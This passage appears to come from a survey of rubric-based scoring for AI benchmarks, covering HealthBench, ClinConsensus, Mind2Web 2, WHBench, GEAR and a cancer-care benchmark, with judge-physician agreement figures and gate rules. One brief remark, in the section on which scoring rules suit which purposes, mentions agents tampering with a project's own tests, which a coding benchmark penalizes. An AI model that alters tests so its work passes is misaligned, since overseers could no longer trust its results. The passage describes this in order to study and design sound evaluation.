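Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 yes/no criteria per case. A response that meets fewer than 10 criteria scores zero. One that meets 10 scores 1/21, and each further criterion adds 1/21, up to full marks for all 30. They chose 10 as the threshold because physicians' own answers met about that many on average.

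The eleven models they tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria but scored only 17.8% to 32.9% under the threshold rule. Part of this drop is automatic, since a response that meets 15 of 30 criteria scores 6/21, or 29%, instead of 50%. Their breakdown by type of criterion is more informative, with responses meeting 60.2% of the general criteria, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of those about the clinical details of the case.

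### Subscores from a flat list

HealthBench has two sets of labels rather than a tree. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes, or kinds of quality. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the UK government's open-source version of the test, 39% of the criteria assess completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% context awareness, 8% communication quality and 4% instruction following. Context awareness includes noticing that the user has left out something important and asking about it.

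An evaluator calculates an axis score by applying the same formula to only the criteria with that label. In the made-up example, accuracy is (10 − 6)/10 = 40%, completeness is 0/5 = 0%, and communication quality is 3/3 = 100%. The total for one response is the average of its axis scores, weighted by the positive points on each axis: (10 × 0.4 + 5 × 0 + 3 × 1)/18 = 7/18. Accuracy carries 56% of the weight here because it has 10 of the 18 positive points, whereas in PaperBench someone set the weight of each branch directly.

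The formula divides by an axis's positive points, so it gives no score when a conversation's rubric has only negative criteria for that axis. Scores for different axes therefore come from different sets of conversations. In Agnoli and colleagues' study, 3,016 responses had an accuracy score, but only 477 had one for instruction following.

The other set of labels divides the conversations into seven themes. The largest are global health (1,097 conversations), which tests whether advice suits local conditions, and responding under uncertainty (1,071). The smallest is response depth (360), which tests whether a response gives the right amount of detail. The remaining themes are communication suited to the user's expertise, context seeking, emergency referrals, and tasks with health data, such as writing a clinical note. A theme's score is the average score of its conversations.

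The two kinds of label can help find different faults. A low score on emergency referrals shows when a model does badly, and a low score on completeness shows what is wrong with its answers. An evaluator can add more labels later without regrading anything, which is much harder with a tree.

### How closely the judge matches physicians

The standard judge is GPT-4.1, which checks one criterion per call. To test it, OpenAI had physicians grade existing responses on the consensus criteria, and released their verdicts. GPT-4.1 scored a macro-F1 of 0.709 against those verdicts. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would score about 0.44.

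Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on 3,000 randomly chosen examples. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another (scores of 0.707 and 0.681).

This is a reason to let the model do the grading, since replacing it with a single physician would not make the verdicts more consistent. Agreement between physicians is a useful reference point, but it's a modest standard and a model can exceed it. Zheng and colleagues trained a small open model on physicians' verdicts and tested it on responses from models it had not seen in training. Its macro-F1 averaged 0.826 against two groups of physicians, while the groups' agreement with each other averaged 0.772. This is possible because a physician's verdicts include personal slips and habits, while a trained judge can learn the typical verdict.

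Agreement also differs from accuracy, as Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on evaluating medical AI. They used the 5,105 examples in which two physicians and GPT-4.1 judged whether a response was free of factual errors.

| Physicians | GPT-4.1: no errors | GPT-4.1: has errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both: no errors | 3,175 | 221 |
| Split | 1,050 | 208 |
| Both: has errors | 246 | 205 |

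If GPT-4.1 was right every time, the physicians' verdicts were 78.5% accurate. If it was wrong whenever at least one physician disagreed with it, its accuracy was 66.2% and the physicians' was about 88%. The table is consistent with both cases, because nobody checked the responses against anything except opinion. Both cases are unlikely extremes, but the range between them is wide.

The table also shows that GPT-4.1 passed 246 (55%) and failed 205 of the 451 responses in which both physicians found errors. Where both physicians found no errors, it failed only 6.5%. If two physicians who agree are usually right, GPT-4.1 misses most factual errors on this criterion. Zhu's judge also tended to answer yes, though much less strongly.

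Many people run HealthBench with a cheaper judge model, which changes the scores. Inspect Evals compares published scores with those it got using a small model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge.

| Model | Published score | With GPT-4o-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| o1 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.16 | 0.22 |

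The order stays the same, but the best models lose points and the weakest gain some. A judge that makes more mistakes in both directions would produce this pattern, since it would overlook some of what good responses contain and give bad responses credit for things they lack. The comparison is rough because only the last two models answered all 5,000 conversations, while the others answered 250, and the Gemini version was newer than the published one.

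### Why physicians disagree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed all 60,896 physician verdicts that OpenAI released, which came from 186 physicians. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one consensus criterion, and 94% of cases have exactly two graders. The graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of verdicts were "met", two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.37.

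They first asked whether some physicians are simply stricter than others, or some criteria harder to meet. To find out, they fitted a model of the form

$$y = \mu + a_{\text{physician}} + b_{\text{criterion}} + e$$

where $y$ is 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", $\mu$ is the average, $a$ is the leniency of the physician, $b$ is the easiness of the criterion and $e$ is everything else. The fit gives an estimate of how much each term varies.

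| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Differences in how strictly physicians grade evidently explain very little of their disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, and the disagreement rate fell by just 0.06 percentage points. Screening out harsh graders, or training graders to a common standard of strictness, would therefore hardly reduce disagreement.

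Borgohain and Mariathas treat the 81.8% as noise in the physicians' judgement of particular cases. But their model has no term for the response, so this share also includes differences that physicians agree on, such as one response mentioning an ambulance and another leaving it out.

A rough calculation can separate the two. If two yes/no verdicts on the same response and criterion differ 22% of the time, the variance from disagreement is half of that, 0.11, or about 60% of the total variance of 0.18. A little over 20% of the total then reflects real differences between responses. Disagreement is still the largest part, but 81.8% overstates it.

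Borgohain and Mariathas then modelled whether the graders of a case disagreed. The criterion being graded explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method. One criterion can be much harder to meet than another without causing many more disagreements.

Other factors also explained little of the disagreement. No two medical specialties differed reliably in how often graders disagreed. Rates varied somewhat by theme, from 19% for responding under uncertainty to 30% for context seeking. Graders disagreed slightly more often on criteria that call for a value judgement, but the wording of criteria and the length of texts together explained about 1% of the variation. A program given the full text of the conversation, response and criterion, converted into numbers, predicted disagreements no better than chance.

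Two factors did matter. The first was the quality of the response, which Borgohain and Mariathas measured by the share of "met" verdicts. Graders disagreed most often on borderline responses and rarely on clearly good or bad ones. When more than 94% of verdicts were "met", they disagreed in only 1.9% of cases. This result is partly circular, since near-unanimous verdicts leave little room for disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas left out the verdicts on the case in question, the pattern remained but explained only 3% of the variation.

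The second factor was missing information. For 711 conversations, physicians had separately decided as a group whether there was any uncertainty and, if so, what kind. Uncertainty was reducible if the user had left something out or phrased the question ambiguously, and irreducible if medicine has no clear answer.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Graders disagreed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
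| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

(The odds of a dispute are 28 to 72 in the last row and 13.2 to 86.8 in the first, and the odds ratio is the first of these divided by the second.)

Real medical uncertainty makes no difference to how often physicians disagree, perhaps because they can easily agree that a response should admit the evidence is unclear. When the user has left out information, however, one physician may want the model to ask a question first, while another may accept a sensible answer that covers the likely possibilities.

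If missing information causes the disputes, benchmark writers could prevent some of them by adding the missing details to the conversation. But they would then lose part of what HealthBench tests, since real users leave things out and a good model should detect that. They might do better to specify in the criterion whether the model must ask for the missing details before answering.

The causal claim is uncertain, however, because nobody assigned the missing information at random, and the consensus criteria for incomplete conversations may be harder to judge for other reasons. The three categories also explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

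No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how often physicians would disagree with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw the same borderline slide again repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians are similarly inconsistent when grading chatbots, much of their disagreement is random, and the obvious remedy is more graders per case.

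The data also cover only the 34 consensus criteria, which are broad. Physicians should find it easier to agree on a specific criterion, such as whether a response says that antibiotics do not treat viruses, than on whether it contains any error. When Hisada and colleagues had pairs of Japanese physicians grade responses on criteria adapted from HealthBench's individual rubrics, raw agreement was 75.6%, close to the figure above, but kappa was 0.51, compared with about 0.37 for the consensus criteria. The physicians, language and cases all differed, so this evidence is only suggestive.

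### HealthBench Professional and the problem of length

Physicians score low on HealthBench. According to Inspect Evals, they scored 0.13 when they wrote answers without AI, and 0.48 when they could see and improve answers from April 2025 models, about the same as those models alone (0.49). In ClinConsensus, physicians' answers met 34% of the criteria that other physicians wrote.

Models may give better answers than a doctor typing into a chat window, but thoroughness also earns many points. Physicians writing a rubric can take the time to list everything a reply could usefully include, whereas they have reasons to be brief when writing a reply. Completeness makes up 39% of the criteria, so a model can raise its score by writing more, even if the user would prefer a shorter answer.

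HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor, is meant to correct for this. It has 525 conversations started by health professionals and 1,135 criteria, about two per conversation. GPT-5.4 judges the responses. A response loses about 1.5 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, so a 4,000-character response loses about 6.

The newer HealthBench Professional also separates current models better than the original. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, left out the original HealthBench because the eight models tested on it scored too close together. It kept the Professional version and labelled the tasks by specialty and type of expertise, with help from a language model.

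All ten leading models scored highest on patient communication, with a median of 69.1. The median was 55.5 for clinical decision-making and 47.0 for medical calculation. Scores on safety and ethics ranged from 21.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra. Some of these categories contain few tasks. Patient communication has at most 32, so small differences in its scores mean little.

The length penalty probably affects some comparisons. With the penalty, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Opus 5.5 in all six named specialties. Without it, Opus met more of the criteria for completeness (84.2% against 73.9%, weighted by points) and slightly more of those for medical accuracy (77.4% against 75.6%). A hospital choosing between the two would need to decide how much it minds long answers, because the adjusted scores use a fixed penalty that may not match its preference.

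### Are the physicians' criteria right?

Kaul and Khurshid checked the criteria of HealthBench Professional against clinical guidelines, the treatment recommendations that medical societies and health authorities publish. They set aside 150 non-medical criteria, such as those on formatting. For each of the other 985, a language model searched guidelines and similar documents for a supporting passage, and the researchers checked results by hand.

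| Result | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A passage supports the criterion | 881 |
| The guideline does not cover it | 67 |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 |
| The guideline says the evidence is unclear | 9 |

The first row is 89% of the 985 criteria. Kaul and Khurshid lower the figure to 86% to allow for mistakes in the check.

Guidelines contradict fewer than 3% of the criteria. Kaul and Khurshid see this low figure as a warning. They cite large studies in which doctors followed guidelines in only about 55% to 60% of their care, and suspect that physicians who write rubrics look things up instead of drawing on experience. This inference seems weak, because the studies date from 2003 and 2012, and doctors can depart from a guideline because they are busy or out of date, without thinking it's wrong.

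They argue more convincingly that guidelines describe typical patients, so a rubric based on them can penalize a better answer for an unusual patient. In their example, an 87-year-old woman with heart disease had swollen feet, a side effect of one of her drugs. Her doctor stopped that drug and reduced the diuretic she took for the swelling. A medical AI system that cited guidelines recommended more of the diuretic. A rubric drawn from the same guidelines might well have rewarded that answer.

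Some researchers have produced criteria without having physicians write them. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used an automated system to turn a lung-cancer guideline into 92 questions with 1,691 criteria. This makes the criteria easy to update and to trace back to the guideline, but the rubric will miss anything the guideline leaves out.

Criteria that are right in one country can also be wrong in another. Hisada and colleagues translated 79 HealthBench conversations into Japanese and had physicians adapt the rubrics to Japanese medicine, for example by replacing foreign emergency numbers with 119 and American blood-pressure categories with Japanese ones. Hisada and colleagues then graded 18 models with both versions of the rubrics.

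The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the average score moved by less than three points. But verdicts flipped on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% from simply rerunning the judge. A developer could use the translated rubric to find the best model, but not to learn what a model gets wrong in Japan, since some of the apparent mistakes would be correct advice there.

### Reusing the rubrics on Google's AI Overviews

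In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues sent 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google and collected the AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above the search results. Google produced one for 96.4% of the questions. GPT-4.1 then graded 3,474 of the Overviews with the physicians' rubrics.

| Criteria | Share of available points |
|---|---|
| All | 38.2% |
| Accuracy | 54.2% |
| Completeness | 21.6% |
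| Context awareness | 32.3% |
| Communication quality | 64.7% |
| Instruction following | 32.4% |

The summaries were easy to read but left a lot out. Even on accuracy, 89% of the lost points were for missing content and 11% for false or harmful statements. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, because the physicians wrote their rubrics for chatbots and the summaries averaged only 283 words.

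The negative criteria revealed errors that the averages hide. For 2,065 of the questions, a physician had named a specific false or dangerous claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the summaries made at least one such claim. Yet 93.4% of summaries passed the general consensus criterion about factual errors where it applied. Of those that passed and also had a specific claim to avoid, 28% made that claim. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4.1 misses many errors when asked a general question. The judge catches a likely mistake much more easily when a physician has written it down in advance.

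Agnoli and colleagues also measured whether the pages Google cited supported the statements in each summary. This support had essentially no correlation (0.01) with scores on the physicians' criteria for accuracy and completeness, and summaries without citations scored about as well as those with them. Checking citations therefore can't replace checking content, because a well-sourced summary can still be incomplete.

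Agnoli and colleagues sorted the questions by how much harm a bad answer could do, and Google's summaries scored 52.4% on high-risk questions but only 26.7% on low-risk ones. Criteria about referrals raised the high-risk score, so the gap is weak evidence that Google takes more care when the stakes are high. The high-risk group includes the emergencies, where many points are for telling the user to get help, and the summaries did this with the right urgency 94.9% of the time. Without the referral criteria, the high-risk score fell to 35.9%, below the 41.3% for medium-risk questions.

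Short rubrics caused a similar problem. Google's summaries scored 76.7% on questions with two or three criteria and 35.7% on those with eight or more, but much of this gap comes from the mix of criteria rather than the difficulty of the questions. Consensus criteria made up 57% of the accuracy and completeness criteria in the short rubrics and 9% in the long ones, and the summaries met 91% of consensus criteria but 43% of specific ones.

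## Mind2Web 2: criteria that must pass before others count

PaperBench and HealthBench use compensatory scoring, in which points earned on one criterion can make up for points lost on another. This works badly when a single mistake makes the whole answer useless. In one test, OpenAI's web agent Operator had to make a shopping list costing between $200 and $600, and its list came to $1,277.97. A flat rubric with one criterion for the budget and nine for the items could still give that list 90%.

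The alternative is non-compensatory scoring, in which some criteria must pass before the others count. The shopping list comes from *Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Ohio State University and Amazon for AI systems that search the web and report what they find, with links to sources. Each task has its own tree rubric, in which some criteria are critical.

### Tasks and trees

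The benchmark has 130 tasks, such as finding five pieces of furniture within a budget. At least two people attempted each task to check that it was feasible and clear. In a trial on 30 tasks, people on average spent 18 minutes and visited 110 web pages per task. Many answers change over time, as prices do, so a stored answer key wouldn't work. But the requirements are known in advance, so a rubric can list them.

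The average tree has 34 leaves, and the largest has 357. Scores move up the tree by a rule that Gou and colleagues call gate-then-average:

$$s = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any critical child scores below 1} \\ \text{average of the non-critical children} & \text{if all critical children score 1} \\ 1 & \text{if all children are critical and score 1} \end{cases}$$

In the furniture task, the budget is critical and the five items are not. Within each item, every requirement is critical, so a wardrobe that meets all but one scores 0. An answer with four suitable items scores 0.8 if it stays within budget and 0 if it doesn't. An answer that stays within budget but has no suitable items also scores 0, whereas a plain average over the budget and the five items would give it one sixth of the points.

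Mind2Web 2 gives partial credit only where a partial answer would be useful. For example, an agent can get partial credit for finding four suitable pieces of furniture, but not for finding a wardrobe that doesn't fit the room. Some nodes are sequential, so a failure at one step fails all later steps. If a task asks for a paper and then its first author's email address, an agent that finds the wrong paper gets no credit for the address.

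### Rubrics as programs

Each rubric is a Python script. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first drafts, using a library of ready-made grading functions. Software ran each draft and returned any error messages to the model until the script worked. The model also reviewed its code against a checklist. People then checked each script by reading it and running it on answers from six search systems. They often had to reword the prompts or allow for reasonable answers that the draft would have rejected.

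To grade an answer, a script first has OpenAI's small model o4-mini extract the relevant names, prices and links, with instructions not to add anything. The model then checks each requirement separately. For a claim with a citation, it gets the text and a screenshot of the cited page, which the software has saved so that later changes to the page don't affect the grade. If the link is dead or irrelevant, the claim counts as unsupported.

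Citation checks are critical wherever a reader could reasonably expect a source, so a correct price fails if it has no link. The script doesn't check whether the cited page is accurate.

To measure the grading program's error rate, one person who knew the tasks graded 720 leaves from 30 answers by hand. The person and the program disagreed on 35. That person and a developer of the grading scripts then reviewed the disagreements and attributed 27 to human error and one to contradictory sources. The other seven were the program's errors, about 1% of the leaves. Three were misjudgements, and four happened because the evidence was in a collapsed section of a web page.

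The 1% error rate is probably a little too low, because the developer reviewed only the disagreements and would have missed any leaf that the person and the program both got wrong. The person and the program agreed on 95% of leaves before the review, which is high compared with the medical judges discussed above. But the questions are also easier, since whether a page lists a certain price is less open to interpretation than whether a medical answer is complete.

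### Results in 2025 and since

Partial completion is the average score at the root of the tree, and success rate is the share of answers with a perfect score. The table shows four of the ten systems.

| System | Partial completion | Success rate | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Search | 0.26 | 0.06 | 314 |
| OpenAI Operator | 0.26 | 0.10 | 160 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.45 | 0.18 | 3,357 |
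| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.54 | 0.28 | 559 |
| Humans (30 tasks only) | 0.79 | 0.54 | 186 |

Gemini wrote six times as much as OpenAI's system but scored lower. Extra material adds no points in these rubric trees, unlike in HealthBench, where many of the points are for thoroughness.

People failed almost half the time, most often by breaking one of the task's explicit conditions. One person listed the University of Waterloo, which is in Canada, as an American institution. These mistakes come from carelessness rather than from tasks being too difficult, and they lower scores sharply when a rubric has many critical criteria.

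Gou and colleagues at first kept the grading scripts for 120 of the tasks secret, partly to stop developers from training on them. In October 2025 they released all the scripts and updated several tasks. *QUEST* (2026) describes how the Ohio State group has since trained its own search agents on artificial tasks paired with rubric trees. Wizwand's *Web Navigation on Mind2Web 2*, a listing of published scores, gives the larger agent 30.7 and OpenAI Deep Research 28. Deep Research's score matches its success rate from 2025, so the new agent seems to have slightly beaten a year-old system, possibly on a somewhat different set of tasks. The comparison is weak evidence of how the best commercial systems of late 2026 would do.

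### The price of one wrong verdict

In the example tree from the PaperBench section, leaf A3 fails, so branch A scores 0.75 and the root scores 0.6875. If A3 were critical, A would score 0 and the root would score (3 × 0 + 1 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.125.

That is the right result if A3 checks the budget and the agent overspent. But suppose the judge made a mistake and A3 should have passed.

| Rule | Root if A3 fails | Root if A3 passes | Effect of the verdict |
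|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.6875 | 0.875 | 0.1875 |
| A3 is critical | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.75 |

A wrong verdict on the leaf does four times as much damage when the leaf is critical. At an error rate of 7 in 720, or about 1%, about 28% of trees with 34 leaves would contain at least one wrong verdict if errors were independent (1 − (713/720)³⁴ ≈ 0.28). Real errors probably cluster in the same trees, so the true share should be lower.

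The judge's errors also don't cancel out, and they lower the scores of good systems more than those of bad ones. One mistaken fail on a critical leaf takes away all of a good answer's points for that branch, while a mistaken pass often doesn't help a bad answer because another critical leaf has failed too. If a branch has five critical leaves and the judge wrongly fails 5% of the leaves that should pass, a perfect branch gets its points only 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

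Judges may be more accurate on the criteria that matter most. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, reports proportionally fewer mismatches between the judge and human graders on mandatory criteria than on optional ones. But accuracy depends on the criterion, and HealthBench's general criterion about factual errors would be a poor one to require before others count, because the judge seems to miss so many of those errors.

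### A minimum number of criteria

The ClinConsensus threshold of 10 criteria out of 30 is only partly non-compensatory, because a response can reach it by meeting any ten. A response could leave out the advice to call an ambulance and still reach the threshold. The criteria have no weights, and Zheng and colleagues leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

The threshold also gives no credit for near misses. Of the 27,500 responses, 2,608 met eight or nine criteria and scored zero. The physicians' answers used to set the threshold met a median of nine criteria, so at least half of them would also have scored zero.

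Applying the threshold ranked the eleven models in the same order as the plain share of criteria met, and any threshold from 6 to 16 gave nearly the same order. The threshold could be more useful for measuring how often a model gives a reasonably thorough answer, though a simple count of responses above it would also show that.

### Larger penalties for unsafe answers

In *WHBench*, Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar (2026) tested 22 models on 47 questions about women's health. Their rubric has 23 criteria, each with points for passing and a penalty for failing. Avoiding unsafe advice adds 6 points and giving it subtracts 5, while following the requested format adds only 2 and failing to do so subtracts only 1. Raw totals range from −58 to +92, and the final score is (raw total + 58) / 150.

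For yes/no criteria, scoring with penalties is the same as taking an ordinary weighted average. Passing the unsafe-advice criterion instead of failing it raises the raw total by 11 points, as if the criterion had a weight of 11 out of 150. The penalties make safety count for more, but other criteria can still compensate for a safety failure.

The penalties don't prevent a well-formatted but dangerous response from scoring well, although Maurya and colleagues write that they do. A response that gives unsafe advice and leaves out a vital warning loses 20 of the 150 points. If it is otherwise perfect, it scores 86.7%, above the 80% required for the label "correct". An otherwise perfect response that failed all five safety criteria would still score 72%, about the average score of the best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A dangerous answer would usually lose points for accuracy as well, but the rule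 doesn't guarantee it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same average score (67.1% and 66.8%), but the judge found unsafe advice or a dangerous omission in 27.0% of Sonnet's responses and 47.5% of GPT-5.4's. If those two criteria had been critical for the whole response, GPT-5.4 couldn't have scored above 52.5%.

It's less clear that the judge was accurate enough for such a gate. When a second judge also rated responses as correct, partly correct or incorrect, the two agreed only 51.6% of the time (kappa 0.238). Kappa for the safety criteria as a group must have been between 0.29 and 0.45, because safety is in neither the top three nor the bottom three of the eight categories. The two judges ranked the models very similarly (correlation 0.916), so the averages are much more trustworthy than the verdicts on single responses.

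### Criteria that depend on each other

Chen and colleagues' survey of rubrics defines criteria as mutually independent units. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* that real criteria often depend on one another. For example, credit for using evidence well should shrink if the facts are wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply only if the response gives medical advice.

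Their method, GEAR, links each criterion to the ones it depends on. If $p_i$ is the judge's verdict on criterion $i$, between 0 and 1, the adjusted verdict is

$$q_i = p_i \prod_j \left( q_j + (1 - q_j)\,\lambda_j \right)$$

where the product runs over the criteria $j$ that $i$ depends on, and $\lambda_j$ is the share of credit that survives if $j$ fails. Lv and colleagues set it to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 where the criterion shouldn't apply at all. The adjusted verdicts then go into the usual weighted sum.

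In the example tree, suppose that A1 and A2 both depend on the failed leaf A3.

| Link to A3 | Credit kept | Branch A | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.75 | 0.6875 |
| Weak prerequisite | 60% | 0.45 | 0.4625 |
| Strong prerequisite | 20% | 0.15 | 0.2375 |
| Hard gate | 0% | 0 | 0.125 |

An unsure judge also lowers the score less. If it gives A3 a 0.5 instead of a 0, the other leaves keep 60% of their credit under a strong prerequisite (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2).

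Lv and colleagues tested this by training two small open models to produce responses that score well under each rule, then comparing the results on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 66.4 with plain summing, 64.0 with hard gates and 72.6 with GEAR. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

Lv and colleagues suspect that hard gates did worst because they discard valid credit when the judge makes mistakes. On 300 human-labelled cases, hard gates kept only 23% of the valid credit, while GEAR kept 65%. This evidence comes from training small models, so it applies only indirectly to evaluation, but noisy verdicts are a problem in both.

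GEAR also needs the links to be found, which a language model did in this study. People judged 91.7% of a sample of its links to be valid, but they didn't look for links it had missed. A simpler fix is to write the condition into the criterion itself, as in "uses evidence well, and the facts are correct". With plain summing, this gave about half of GEAR's improvement.

*WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, uses a simpler version in which a failed prerequisite fails only the criteria that depend on it. This limits the effect of a failure better than zeroing a whole branch does, at least when the branch includes unrelated criteria.

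### Which purposes suit which rule

*KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, argues most directly for non-compensatory scoring. A financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm however well it is written up, so partial credit rewards fluency and hides the mistake. In KWBench, a response that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero, and one that passes them all scores 0.40 before any optional criteria count. Each mandatory criterion must correspond to a specific failure with real consequences, which should stop rubric writers from calling everything mandatory.

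*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long conversations, gives a good reason to limit gates. A gate treats one miss the same as twenty, so it discards information about how close a model came. The benchmark therefore uses gates only for failures that nothing else can offset, such as recommending lilies, which are poisonous to cats. Otherwise, the score it uses to rank models gives partial credit.

Compensatory scoring seems better for finding what to fix and for measuring progress on tasks that models mostly fail, as they did on PaperBench in 2025. Non-compensatory scoring is better for deciding whether someone can use an answer without checking it, or whether a system is safe enough to release. It also needs a more accurate judge, so the best must-pass criteria are ones that ordinary software can check.

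*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, gives partial credit for most criteria but keeps the score below 100% if an agent fails a "blocker". Only 14 of the 100 released tasks have gates that set the score to zero, for example if an agent tampers with the project's own tests. A program can check for such tampering with almost no risk of error.

An evaluator can also calculate both kinds of score from the same verdicts, but only if the judge grades every leaf. By default, the Mind2Web 2 scripts save money by skipping any leaf that an earlier failure has made irrelevant. For example, if the budget check fails, the judge doesn't assess the furniture.

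## Cancer care and safety testing: reporting a profile instead of one score

Every scoring rule described so far produces a single number, so someone has to decide how much weight to give a safety failure relative to a missing detail. An evaluator can avoid this decision by reporting a profile, which lists a model's subscores without adding them up. Two benchmarks from October 2026 do this, one on cancer care and one on safety. They show how much information a total can leave out, but their smaller subscores need careful reading.

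### From three oncologists' templates to 17,688 criteria

Nasopharyngeal carcinoma is a cancer of the upper throat, behind the nose, which doctors treat mainly with radiotherapy. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NPC-RubricBench, a benchmark built from the records of 405 patients at two Chinese hospitals. It divides care into six phases: work-up (the tests needed before diagnosis and treatment), diagnosis, staging (establishing how far the cancer has spread), treatment, toxicity (side effects) and follow-up. In each of the 941 cases, the model receives only one patient's records up to a decision point and answers a question, such as which further tests the patient needs.

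Three radiation oncologists agreed on what a good answer requires in each phase and wrote the requirements as templates with blanks. One template requires a response to identify the patient's main symptoms. For one patient, the completed criterion requires the response to identify a lump on the left side of the neck that had been present for 20 days. A template applies only if the patient's records contain the relevant fact. A language model helped fill in the blanks, and the oncologists reviewed the results.

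The average case has 18.8 criteria. Templates let three specialists cover hundreds of patients, whereas 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics. However, a mistake in a template affects every patient the template applies to.

Each criterion belongs to one of five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it measures | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Quality | Whether the conclusion or plan is right | 4,753 |
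| Evidence Grounding | Whether the response finds and uses the key facts in the records | 2,773 |
| Status Determination | Whether it correctly judges the patient's current state, and whether the evidence is sufficient for a decision | 3,069 |
| Evidence Faithfulness | Whether it avoids inventing or distorting facts | 2,880 |
| Safety Adherence | Whether it avoids specific unsafe conclusions and actions | 4,213 |

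Evidence Faithfulness and Safety Adherence use yes/no criteria. In the other three dimensions, a criterion earns 1 if the response meets it, 0 if the response doesn't address it and −0.5 if the response gets it wrong. Some criteria also allow 0.5 for a correct but incomplete answer. The score for a dimension is the average over its criteria, multiplied by 100 and clipped to between 0 and 100. One follow-up response met one of its seven Decision Quality criteria, partly met three and didn't address three, so it scored 100 × (1 + 3 × 0.5) / 7, or 35.7.

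Zhang and colleagues don't combine the scores for the five dimensions, because a model can do well on one and badly on another. In work-up, the small model Qwen3-4B Thinking scored 99 for Evidence Grounding, 92 for Evidence Faithfulness and 98 for Safety Adherence, but 29 for Status Determination and 12 for Decision Quality. It read the records correctly but recommended hardly any of the necessary tests. Averaging the five scores gives 66, which would make the model look mediocre rather than useless for this job.

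That model had the highest safety score in work-up of the 30 models tested, and the lowest score for decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest safety score (62) and the third-highest score for decisions (90). The safety criteria for work-up penalize premature conclusions and unnecessary tests, so a model can score well by suggesting very little.

### How well the judge matched the doctors

The judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which checked one criterion at a time. To validate it, three physicians independently graded 108 responses from 12 cases, without knowing which model had written them or how the judge had graded them. The table shows how often the verdicts matched exactly.

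| Dimension | Judge and physicians | Between physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Quality | 76.3% | 77.6% |
| Evidence Grounding | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| Status Determination | 69.0% | 69.3% |
| Evidence Faithfulness | 84.8% | 99.0% |
| Safety Adherence | 91.2% | 95.7% |
| All criteria | 80.1% | 84.0% |

In the first three rows, the judge agreed with a physician about as often as two physicians agreed with each other. On Evidence Faithfulness, which covers whether a response invented something, the physicians hardly ever disagreed with each other, but the judge disagreed with them on 15% of the criteria. Doctors evidently find this question easy, so most of these disagreements are probably the judge's mistakes. This problem is not visible in the overall figures of 80% and 84%.

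Agreement also varied by phase, from 95.6% in diagnosis to 63.5% in toxicity. Each phase had only two cases, so these percentages are rough, but the lower agreement is a reason to be careful with the toxicity scores.

### What the total hides about cancer care

The next table shows Decision Quality for three of the models. The last two columns give the share of Decision Quality criteria, pooled across all 30 models, on which a response omitted the required decision or got it wrong.

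| Phase | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Left out | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-up | 96.7 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| Diagnosis | 94.7 | 87.4 | 93.0 | 11.3% | 15.4% |
| Staging | 54.2 | 56.0 | 52.4 | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Treatment | 94.3 | 69.4 | 83.7 | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| Toxicity | 79.3 | 70.0 | 69.2 | 16.6% | 7.1% |
| Follow-up | 82.0 | 72.7 | 62.8 | 30.4% | 1.0% |

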